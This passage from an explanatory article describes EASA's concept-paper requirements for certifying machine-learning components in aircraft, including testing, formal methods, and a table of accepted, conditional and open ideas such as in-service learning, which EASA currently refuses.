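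In the concept paper, EASA requires applicants to test the model against each of its requirements, analyse its stability and try difficult cases, in addition to providing statistical evidence. It calls formal methods, which prove a property mathematically, promising for the robustness objective, but says that they appear limited to local evaluations. For example, a proof may show that no small change to one image can make the model stop detecting an aircraft in it, but the proof would not cover images from other encounters.

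This mix of evidence is reasonable for a pilot aid in a light aircraft, where testing can feasibly verify the permitted failure rates. It is less convincing for levels A and B, because several kinds of evidence that all omit the same rare condition do not prove that the condition is harmless. According to a report EASA published, the concept papers also leave areas where researchers still have to find efficient and practicable means of compliance.

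### Accepted, conditional and open

In the table, "accepted" means that EASA has adopted an idea in its concept paper, not that it has approved a product on that basis.

| Idea | Status | Condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| W-shaped process | Accepted | In the concept paper since 2021 |
| Declared domain for the learned component | Accepted | EASA gives little help with finding the right parameters |
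| Explanations for developers and users | Accepted | EASA treats the two separately since 2024 |
| Error bound from a test set | Accepted with conditions | Needs a large, separate test set, and possibly a new one if the results lead to changes in the model |
| Synthetic test images | Accepted with conditions | Should supplement real data, except for some models that imitate another program |
| Rounding or removing weights after training | Accepted with conditions | The applicant must assess the effect on the model's behaviour |
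| Unsupervised learning | Accepted with conditions | Only up to level D or its equivalents for now |
| Complexity bounds for large networks | Open | EASA allows them, but they are usually too loose to be useful |
| Assurance levels A and B | Open | EASA wants more evidence as criticality rises, but no approved product shows how much |
| Autonomous use | Open | Only the 2026 draft covers Level 3 |
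| Claims about closed-loop flight | Open | The learning objectives concern performance on given data sets |
| Learning in service | Refused for now | The applicant must confirm that the system cannot do it |

In the table, EASA is clearest about applications that keep learning in service, which it wrote in 2024 "will not be accepted by EASA at this stage". Daedalean never asked EASA to accept them, since both reports assume fixed weights. An operator that wants a better network must therefore have the developer train a new version and show again that it meets the objectives. The new version also needs test data that did not guide its design, so any failures the developers study and learn from must be removed from the test set.
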